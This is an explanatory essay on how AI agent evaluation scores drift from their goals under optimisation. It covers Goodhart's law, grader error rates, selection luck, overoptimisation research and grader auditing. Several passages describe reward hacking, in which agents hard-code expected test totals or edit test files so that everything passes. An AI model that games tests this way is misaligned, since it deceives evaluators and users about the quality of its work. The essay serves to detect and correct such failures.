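# When an AI agent's score stops tracking the truth: Goodhart failures in agent evaluation and how to combine independent checks

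## What an agent's score stands for

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a task in many steps. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, looks at the result of each step and chooses the next. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and gather research. People choosing an agent usually start from a number, such as the share of test problems it solved, a judge's rating, or a "trust score" that mixes several measurements. They want to know whether the agent's work is right and whether they can rely on it. The number can stop tracking either one, especially once somebody tries to raise it. Economists and social scientists described this problem, usually called Goodhart's law, in the 1970s.

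The *goal* is what the evaluator wants to know or obtain, such as correct work. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. The *score* is the number an evaluation reports, and it is always a proxy.

### One run, from task to score

Suppose an online shop charges a delivery fee on an empty basket, and an evaluator wants to see whether a coding agent can fix the bug. Most of the terms below appear in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The *task* consists of the bug report and the criteria for success. The agent receives a copy of the shop's code in an isolated environment, with tools for reading, editing and running it. Each attempt is a *trial*. The evaluation software records every output, tool call and result, and this record is the *trajectory*.

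At the end, the agent reports that it has fixed the bug, but that message is weak evidence that it did. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the shop, the outcome is the state of the code.

A *grader* then turns the run into a verdict. It can be a script, a second language model or a person. For coding tasks it is usually a test suite, a set of small programs that call the code with fixed inputs and compare the answers with the expected ones. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used one, is built from bug reports in popular Python projects and graded with tests. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. The verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the benchmark score is the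 average over all tasks. An agent that passes 400 of 500 tasks scores 80%.

The 80% is a score for both the model and its *agent harness*, the surrounding software the model needs to feed it inputs and carry out its tool calls. Anthropic points out that an evaluation of "an agent" tests both together. The same model may score differently in another harness.

A grader can accept a run that missed the goal, which is a *false pass*, or fail a run that met it, which is a *false rejection*. If F of a benchmark's P passes are false and it also has R false rejections, the agent met the goal in P − F + R runs. An agent that passes 400 of 500 tasks scores 80%. With 40 false passes and 10 false rejections, it completed only 370 tasks, or 74%. With 25 mistakes of each kind, the 80% score would be correct even though the grader misjudged 50 tasks.

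### What readers infer from "80% on 500 tasks"

Taken literally, the figure means that 400 outputs were judged a "pass". Readers usually also infer that those outputs were correct, that the agent did the work, that it would do so again, and that it would do so on their own tasks. Any one of these inferences can be false while the others are true.

What counts as correct depends on the grader. If the shop's tests try three baskets, a patch that handles those three and mishandles a fourth will pass. Graders also reject correct work fairly often. For example, a task may ask for a script without naming a file path, while the tests look for it in one particular place. An audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench found this flaw. Some rejections are harder to judge. In an airline problem from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking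 policy. The grader failed it, though Anthropic considers the result better for the user. Whether this was a false rejection depends on whose goal counts, and the airline might well consider the rejection correct.

A correct output can still be poor evidence about the agent. Suppose the agent finds the official fix on the internet and copies it. The shop's bug is gone, but the evaluator has learned little about whether the agent can repair bugs that nobody has repaired before. The same is true if the model saw the problem and its answer in training. Both are forms of *contamination*, the exposure of a model to test problems or answers. NIST, the US standards agency, judges such cases by the evaluator's intent in a background page from November 2025. It sets aside whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement either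 way. Evaluators have already caught agents using unintended solutions, which a pass rate does not reveal.

Failures can also mislead. Britain's AI Security Institute reports that bugs sometimes interfere with an agent's ability to solve a task, so the pass rate alone could understate what the agent can do. Unlike in a false rejection, the grader correctly marks the task as incomplete, but it is a mistake to blame the agent. The institute now analyses trajectories as well as counting outcomes, partly for this reason.

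Whether the agent would succeed again is a question about repetition, and one trial per task cannot answer it. Language models vary from run to run. Take two agents that both score 80%. One solves 400 of the tasks every time and the other 100 never; the other agent has an 80% chance on every task. Anthropic describes two measures that separate them. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For the steady agent both stay at 80% however large k is. For the erratic one, assuming that attempts are independent, three attempts give

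pass@3 = 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 99%

pass^3 = 0.8³ ≈ 51%

A programmer who can try several patches and keep one that works might prefer the erratic agent, but a company that lets an agent deal with customers unsupervised should not.

External validity is whether a result carries over to settings outside the study, such as from a benchmark to the reader's own tasks. A benchmark average depends on its mix of tasks. Suppose 400 of the 500 tasks are easy and 100 are hard, and the agent solves 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. It scores 80%. For a team whose work is half hard, the same agent would succeed 57.5% of the time, even if the grader made no errors and nobody cheated. Private code, vaguer requests or a different harness could change the figure further, in a direction that is hard to predict without testing.

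### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to raise the score. The best-known statements about what happens when people try to raise one come from monetary policy, social science and university administration, and they make different claims.

In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets. They wanted low inflation but could not control it directly, so they tried to control a measure of the money supply that had moved steadily with national income. Britain had changed its approach to monetary management in 1971, and the economist Charles Goodhart examined the troubled results in a 1975 paper, republished as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He later called this a humorous, throwaway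 line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, in *Goodhart's law* (2018). Oil shocks and a property bust could explain why many monetary relationships weakened in those years, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell arguably stated the idea before Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a number for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test.

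Two decades later, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version that most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about the audit of British universities, and its example is the 2.1, the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

Goodhart's remark is about inference: a relationship that held while people only observed it may fail once they use it to control outcomes, even if nobody cheats. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) contrasts this with Campbell's focus on how metrics distort behaviour and lead people to exploit them. Campbell also claimed that the activity itself suffers, which Goodhart's remark does not mention. In Texarkana, the test stopped measuring learning, and pupils spent lessons on answers they had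 no other use for. For agents, Goodhart's remark implies that a benchmark may stop predicting useful work, while Campbell's second claim implies that the agents may also come to write worse software.

Strathern's sentence is the easiest to remember but, read literally, the least accurate. It describes an all-or-nothing change, whereas Campbell describes one of degree. A score that developers have aimed at for a month may still carry a good deal of information. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise tie the importance of the effect to how strongly the proxy is optimised, and that version is more useful to a reader of benchmark scores.

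### Poor from the start, or poor under pressure

People often invoke Goodhart's law for any bad metric, which blurs the difference between measures that stop tracking the goal and measures that never tracked it well. Manheim gives an example of the second kind: counting the lines a programmer writes, which is easier than judging the quality of the code. The line count can mislead even if no one games it. The tests that look for a script in a place the task didn't state have the same problem, and they would fail good work from the start.

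Other measures work until people act on them. Researchers at the University of Bonn (2023) retell a case from colonial Hanoi, where the French government paid for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. Before the payments, a tail was a reasonable sign of a dead rat. Soon people saw live rats without tails in the city, presumably left to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. Manheim and Garrabrant sort such effects into four types and reserve the term *Goodhart effect* for this kind of change, in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse.

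These two problems call for different evidence. An evaluator can detect a measure that was poor from the start by comparing its scores with careful inspection of some ordinary runs. The same comparison gives false reassurance about the other problem, because it shows only how the grader behaved before agents were optimized against it. A test suite that scored last year's agents accurately may score this year's inaccurately, even if the suite hasn't changed.

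In practice the two often occur in the same grader. A patch could always pass the shop's three test baskets without fixing the calculation. This seldom mattered while human programmers wrote the patches, because nearly everyone who got the three baskets right had fixed the calculation. An agent under pressure to pass might hard-code the three expected totals and leave the calculation broken.

### Where the pressure comes from

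*Optimisation pressure* is how hard something pushes a proxy upwards. Three sources put this pressure on an agent's score, even when the developer is honest.

Training is the most familiar. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. If the reward comes from a grader, that includes any trick that satisfies the grader. Getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called *reward hacking*. NIST notes that developers of leading models met this problem as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development. It can matter even if a developer doesn't train on the benchmark itself, since habits learned from similar graders may carry over.

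Selection can optimize a score without any learning. A developer might build thirty versions of an agent, with different instructions and harnesses, run them all on the benchmark and publish the best result. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as a decision-maker who cannot see the goal G and so keeps only options whose proxy value M reaches a threshold c. The surviving options include good ones and ones whose proxy value happens to overstate how well they meet the goal. Buyers who choose the top entry on a leaderboard add another round of selection.

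The agent itself also searches during a run, trying something, reading the error message and trying again. This is much of what makes it useful, but it is searching for whatever will count as success, which may not be the intended solution. NIST considers this problem particularly acute for agents because they often have powerful tools. An agent that can write and execute code, or reach the internet, has many more unintended ways to solve a task than a chatbot that can only reply.

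An evaluator has a fair chance of seeing the agent's search, because the trajectory records each step. Selection is harder to detect from outside, because the published trajectories look the same whether the developer chose the agent from thirty versions or built only one.

### Choosing between agents A and B

A hypothetical team of six engineers maintains a company's invoicing software. They want an agent that can take routine bug reports and return patches, which the engineers will review only lightly. They are choosing between two products that cost the same. On the same benchmark of 500 coding tasks, agent A passed 400 (80%) and agent B passed 380 (76%). The team knows nothing else about them.

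A has the higher score and may be the right choice. The team can use inaccurate scores as long as they put the two agents in the right order. If the grader scored both agents too high by the same amount, A would still be ahead.

But grading errors may not affect both agents equally. Suppose that 30 of A's passes are false and the grader wrongly rejected 5 of its solutions, while B has 6 false passes and 8 false rejections. Then A solved 375 tasks and B solved 382, so A solved 7 fewer even though its score still shows 20 more passes. Different amounts of pressure could produce this pattern, for instance if A's developer had trained against similar test suites and B's had not. NIST raises the same worry about comparing models, because loopholes in effect penalise those that adhere more closely to the intent of the instructions. The agent with the lower score could therefore be the better choice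 for the invoicing team.

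## How optimisation separates a score from its goal

Optimisation pressure could have inflated agent A's score more than agent B's in any of the four ways that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, repeating a test many times averages out luck but does not help if the agent edits the test.

### Four ways to break the link

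In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing the highest score selects for luck. When a developer publishes the highest-scoring of thirty equally good versions of an agent, that version may have succeeded on a few tasks that it usually fails, so its score overstates what it can do. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error.

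*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Suppose a language model grades research agents partly by how many sources they cite. Among ordinary reports, those with fifteen sources are usually better than those with three. An agent optimised against this grader might cite two hundred, most of them irrelevant. The designers never saw a report like that when they chose the measure. The cause can also be physical. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

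*Causal* Goodhart occurs when somebody intervenes on the measure, or on something connected to it, and the intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose agents that run the tests before finishing write more correct patches, because careful agents tend to do both. A developer notices this and adds an instruction to run the tests at the end. Now every agent runs them, including agents that ignore the results, so running them no longer distinguishes careful agents from careless ones. The patches don't improve as much as the old correlation suggested, though they need not get worse.

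*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party whose aims differ from the evaluator's. For example, an agent rewarded in training for passing tests may learn to edit the test file so that everything passes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, and the Hanoi rat farms are another example. The second party can also be a developer who knows how buyers will choose.

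These effects often occur together. A developer might pick the luckiest of thirty agents, several of which also edit their tests.

### How much of a winning score is luck

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let V be a candidate's true value, E the error in measuring it and U the score:

U = V + E

Assume that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Zero then stands for an average candidate. Now suppose that all we know about a candidate is its score U. Since V and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, they must on average contribute equally to it:

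average V, given U = U/2

If the variances differ, the true value's share of the score is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)), which shrinks as the test gets noisier. The same formula appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studies reward models.

Next, take the candidate with the highest score out of 100. U has variance 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. This gives

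expected score of the winner ≈ 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55

expected true value of the winner ≈ 3.55 / 2 ≈ 1.77

Half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is luck. If the evaluator retests the winner with fresh errors, its score will average 1.77. An evaluator who could see V directly would have found a candidate at 2.51, so selecting by the noisy score still achieved about 70% of the possible gain. As the number of candidates grows, the expected true value keeps rising, but the expected score rises faster. With 10,000 candidates, the expected true value is 2.72 and the expected score is 5.45.

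### The best of 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that the organisers had let a few companies test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Some of the authors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

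If all 27 variants were equally good and their measurement errors were independent and normal, the best score would exceed the true level by about two standard deviations of measurement error on average. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real and luck adds less. When true values vary as much as the errors do, as in the calculation above, luck adds about 1.4 standard deviations.

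On a coding benchmark this could be a large effect. Take the erratic agent from earlier, which has an 80% chance on each of 500 tasks. Its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

A developer who ran it 27 times and published the best run would report about 83.6%. The extra 3.6 points are nearly the whole gap between agents A and B. Doing the same with the steady agent would add nothing, because it always solves the same 400 tasks.

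Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard ban companies from withdrawing scores and limit private variants, for instance to three at a time. With three equally good variants, the expected bonus from luck falls to about 0.85 standard deviations. But a company could run several rounds of three, so I think the ban on withdrawing scores is more important.

Private testing also gives a company data it can train on. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test set, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Unlike a gain from luck, this one would persist in any fresh sample of Arena prompts, whether or not the model had become more useful elsewhere.

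### Why the tail of the error matters

The calculation for 100 candidates assumed normally distributed errors, which are very rarely extreme. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential decay. Financial returns are a standard example. A grader's errors would be roughly heavy-tailed if it were usually accurate but occasionally gave a terrible output an enormous score.

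An extremely high score can come from excellent work, a large error or some of each. If errors are normally distributed, huge errors are so rare that an extremely high score usually reflects good work as well. If errors are heavy-tailed and true values are not, a huge error alone is the most likely explanation, and the work may be no better than average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a version of both claims. They considered an evaluator who accepts any option whose score exceeds a threshold, and raised that threshold indefinitely. Both results assume that the error is independent of the true value and that the true value has a finite mean. If the error's tail is light enough (normal errors qualify) and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit. If the error is subexponential, a slightly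 stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average approaches that of an option picked at random, even though the accepted options' scores keep rising.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish weak Goodhart, where further optimisation stops helping, from strong Goodhart, where it does harm. They studied a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with independent errors in the score. With exponential errors, the goal's expected value rises as optimisation increases, then levels off. With power-law errors, a common heavy-tailed kind, it rises and then drops sharply towards the average. Among the top-scoring options, a higher score then goes with a lower true value. This happens because a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by a wide margin, and the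 margin grows with the threshold. A poor option needs a larger error to reach a given score, so the poor options that reach it tend to overshoot by more.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective an evaluator can safely be when errors are long-tailed. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, the evaluator should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the evaluator should keep at least the top 14%, and picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the normal example, picking the best of 100 worked well even though the correlation was only 0.71. A correlation measured over ordinary candidates is therefore a poor guide to how well a score will work under selection, unless the evaluator also knows something about the largest errors.

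El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that even when errors are heavy-tailed, the score becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring candidates if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. This might apply where a few candidates are hundreds of times better than the rest.

### When the error depends on quality

The reassuring results all require errors that are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is unrealistic. They give an example in which normally distributed errors do not prevent the failure. True values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Options whose true value is within one unit of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the options near the average, because only their scores can exceed their true values. However high the threshold, the typical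 accepted option has a true value within one unit of the average.

Selecting for high scores can be worse than picking at random. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies normal errors whose variance depends on the true value, which has upper and lower limits. If the variance is largest at one true value, increasingly strict selection leads to that value, even if it is a bad one. This seems plausible for agents. A test suite's scores might be consistent for ordinary correct patches but erratic for strange, broken ones, with most of these failing and a few getting full marks.

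| Error | Other assumptions | True value of what gets selected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, or similarly light-tailed | Independent of true value, which has a finite mean and no upper limit | Rises without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Subexponential | Independent of true value, which has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail | Returns to the average | Kwa and colleagues |
| Exponential | Independent of true value, which is uniform between 0 and 1 | Rises, then stays level | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
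| Power law with finite variance | Independent of true value, which is uniform between 0 and 1 | Rises, then falls to the average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Normal, with variance that depends on true value | True value has upper and lower limits, and the variance peaks at a single value | Approaches the value where errors vary most | Gui and colleagues |

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the same problem becomes a contest between two groups. Someone generates n answers and submits the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n. It succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out what happens when both groups have normally distributed scores. Accuracy first rises and later falls if correct answers have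 the higher average score but wrong answers have the larger spread. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

The formula gives an approximate scale, not the exact peak, but it shows how sensitive the result is to the spread of the wrong answers' scores. When correct answers score one unit higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1, wrong answers catch up at about 7 answers if their standard deviation is 1.5, and at about 3,000 if it is 1.25. Accuracy can start to fall well before wrong answers catch up, so the formula does not give a safe number of answers to try.

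### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the classic measurements, using reward models. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and it gives each answer a score. Developers optimise against that score as a proxy for what people want. Checking thousands of optimised answers with people would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, with six billion parameters, in place of people. They used the preferences of this "gold" model to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold model's score for the result.

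To measure how hard they had optimised, they used the *KL divergence* between the original model and the optimised one. It describes how far a model's behaviour has moved. Take an answer from the optimised model and ask how many times likelier that model was to produce it than the original. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, over the optimised model's answers:

KL = sum over all answers x of P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

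Here P(x) is the probability of the answer under the optimised model and Q(x) its probability under the original. If the two models behave identically, the divergence is zero. For best-of-n the researchers used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.6 for the best of 100 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score from best-of-n followed the curve

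R(d) = d(a − b d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The constant a sets how quickly selection helps at first, and b how quickly the harm builds up. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). After that it declines, while the proxy score carries on rising. The researchers chose this form using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well.

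The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance to the peak and so four times the KL divergence. If the gain peaked at the best of 100, it would not return to zero until about the best of five million. Selecting somewhat too hard therefore loses part of the gain but is still better than not selecting at all. This conclusion extrapolates from a fitted curve, though, and would not hold for a grader with a loophole that every strong search finds.

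Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their scores stayed reliable under more optimisation pressure. More training data also helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(a − b log d), and needed far more KL divergence to reach the same result. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the optimisation pressure from two different methods.

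If the proxy's errors had been normal and independent of answer quality, the gold score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues reached a compatible explanation by examining two open reward models, whose score distributions looked light-tailed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, in which case the decline would have to come from errors that depend on quality.

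The experiment could not test whether the gold model reflects what people want, which is a large gap because the gold model is only a stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

### What later experiments changed

Later work has reproduced the rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve fitted to reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that performance improved and then declined under standard best-of-n, but kept improving under a selection rule that penalised unfamiliar answers.

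Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explained the initial rise and added the role of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They modelled the true values of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of n draws is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n. The gain therefore grows with the square root of the KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues had observed.

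The amount of preference data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they cannot help anyone find an answer better than the best of about 2M draws. In the experiments, the peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 comparisons and 300,000, the largest number tested. Log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse. A modest increase in data therefore does not justify much more optimisation.

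Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, selecting from up to 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was better than average. The six exceptions all involved writing Python programs. With one reward model, accuracy peaked when the top-scoring program was chosen from 2, and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it was chosen from 32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and choosing the top-scoring of 32 programs lowered it by between 7.6 and 17.1 points compared with picking one at random.

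Over-optimisation is therefore a real risk but far from universal, at least for moderate selection. Its concentration in programming is a concern for anyone who evaluates coding agents, although these graders were learned reward models, not test suites. A good result at n = 32 also doesn't guarantee one at n = 1,000, because as n grows, the winner comes from an ever smaller group at the top of the grader's range. At n = 64, about half of winners come from the top 1% of scores. A defect confined to that 1% could ruin the selection while barely affecting the grader's average accuracy. In this data, however, a check of overall ranking accuracy predicted which cases were at risk almost as well as a check of the top scores did.

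Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising KL divergence from the original model, which keeps the new model's behaviour close to the original's. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve true performance at a given KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can also fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally produce an answer that the proxy greatly overrates. This can make its average proxy score arbitrarily high while its KL divergence stays close to zero and its true performance is no better than before.

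### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, in a common model of reinforcement learning, a proxy is almost never safe no matter how hard it is optimised. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

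The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action, and the policy does not change over time. The set of policies must contain an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. If a proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, then they rank all the policies in the set in the same order.

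The reason is geometrical. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later occurrences discounted. Suppose the goal is x + y, where x and y are two of these discounted counts, and the proxy is x alone. Raising x by one and lowering y by two improves the proxy but harms the goal. An open set of policies allows a small version of every such trade-off. Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy reward does not help, because they also include an open set.

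Safe proxies can exist when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. They proved that, on a finite set of policies, every reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The result does not guarantee that the proxy an evaluator is using is safe.

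A hackable proxy can still be useful. The definition requires only one pair of policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward, however small the loss and however unlikely an optimiser is to make that switch. The definition is also symmetrical, so a policy with a low proxy score and a very high true reward counts too, even if training is unlikely to produce it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

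In the normal example, when V and E have equal variance, the score puts a quarter of all pairs of candidates in the wrong order, so a large pool contains thousands of pairs that fail the test for unhackability. Yet picking the best of 100 by that score gains 1.77 standard deviations of true value. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for a definition that separates reasonable proxies from unrelated ones. Under that definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, a correlated proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than a reference policy. This definition is closer to what a buyer cares about, which is whether optimisation left them worse off.

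Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must restrict the available policies or limit optimisation to prevent hacking. The invoicing team is choosing between only two agents, but the agents' developers searched a far larger set before offering them.

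## Testing whether the grader is right

The invoicing team can measure how often a grader misjudges each agent's work, even though it cannot see how hard each developer optimised its agent. Suppose the team runs both agents on 200 bugs that its engineers have already fixed, and uses the company's own test suite as the grader. Agent A passes 112 tasks (56%) and agent B passes 120 (60%). This reverses the public benchmark's ranking, but the new ranking may also be wrong.

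### How grading errors can reverse a ranking

Let p be the agent's true success rate, a the chance that correct work passes and b the chance that wrong work passes. Passes come from correct work that the grader accepts and from wrong work that it accepts, so

observed pass rate = p·a + (1 − p)·b

With a perfect grader, a = 1 and b = 0, so the observed rate equals p. Suppose agent A's true success rate is 0.6 and agent B's is 0.5. The test suite passes 90% of the correct patches from either agent, but it also passes 5% of A's wrong patches and 30% of B's.

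A: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.54 + 0.02 = 56%

B: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%

A fixed 120 bugs and B fixed 100, but B has the higher score. Four of A's passes are false, compared with 30 of B's.

The reversal depends on a or b differing between the two agents. If a and b were the same for both, the gap between their scores would be (a − b) times the gap between their true success rates. As long as correct work passed more often than wrong work, the better agent would still score higher, though by less than the true gap. In this example, B scores higher than A once the suite accepts more than 22% of B's wrong patches.

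Two agents can differ this much in b because b depends on what their wrong work looks like. A's bad patches might crash, which almost any test would catch, while B's might fail only on unusual invoices that nobody wrote a test for. Here the same suite grades 92% of A's patches correctly and 80% of B's, so a single accuracy figure for the grader, such as 90%, is not enough to compare two agents.

### Estimating the error rates

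To find out, the team needs people to recheck some of the work more carefully than the tests did. For each agent, it draws a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures. It mixes the patches together and removes the agents' names. It also removes the verdicts, because someone who knows that a patch passed may look for faults less carefully. Two engineers then judge each patch separately against the bug report, trying inputs that the test suite does not cover, and a third settles disagreements.

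The team has to check samples of both passes and failures, because false passes appear only among the passes and false rejections only among the failures.

Let s be the observed pass rate, v the share of passes that the engineers find correct and w the share of failures that they find correct. The true success rate is

p = s·v + (1 − s)·w

For B, v is 75% (90 of 120 passes) and w is 12.5% (10 of 80 failures), which gives 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 50%. The grader's error rates follow from the same numbers:

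a = s·v / p = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9

b = s·(1 − v) / (1 − p) = 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3

The share of wrong work that the suite accepts, b, is easily confused with the share of passes that are false. For B, the suite accepts 30% of wrong work, and 25% of passes are false.

Once the team knows a and b, it can correct a later score without judging everything again, by solving the first formula for p:

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

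Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The correction holds only while new runs resemble the sampled ones. A new model, a new harness or more training against similar tests could change b, and the team would then need a new sample.

The correction also magnifies errors when a and b are close. An error of 3 percentage points in the score becomes 3.5 points in the corrected rate when a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, but 15 points when a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. In the second case, the team should withhold the score and repair the grader.

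Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If the engineers check 40 passes and 40 failures from each agent, the standard error of the difference between the two corrected rates is about 4 points. They would then detect the true gap of 10 points more often than not, but not reliably. If the range of uncertainty around the estimated gap includes zero, the team should report that it does not know which agent is better. Even if the engineers find no false passes in a sample of 30, the true share could still be nearly 10%.

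### Cheaper checks, and a checklist

Before paying for expert time, an evaluator can test the grader on work whose quality is already known. On a bug-fixing benchmark, an agent that does nothing should score 0%, and the reference solutions should score 100%. Any other result reveals a fault. Passing both tests is weaker evidence that the grader is right, because wrong patches are rarely empty and correct ones rarely match the reference.

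In 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the simulated customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that the do-nothing agent, which returned empty responses, therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35%.

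On those tasks the database was in the right state, so experts who checked only the database would have agreed with the grader. But the empty responses gave no evidence that the agent understood airline rules. Zhu and colleagues therefore separate two conditions. *Outcome validity* means that the grader gives a positive result if and only if the task succeeded, and a and b measure how far a grader falls short of this. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

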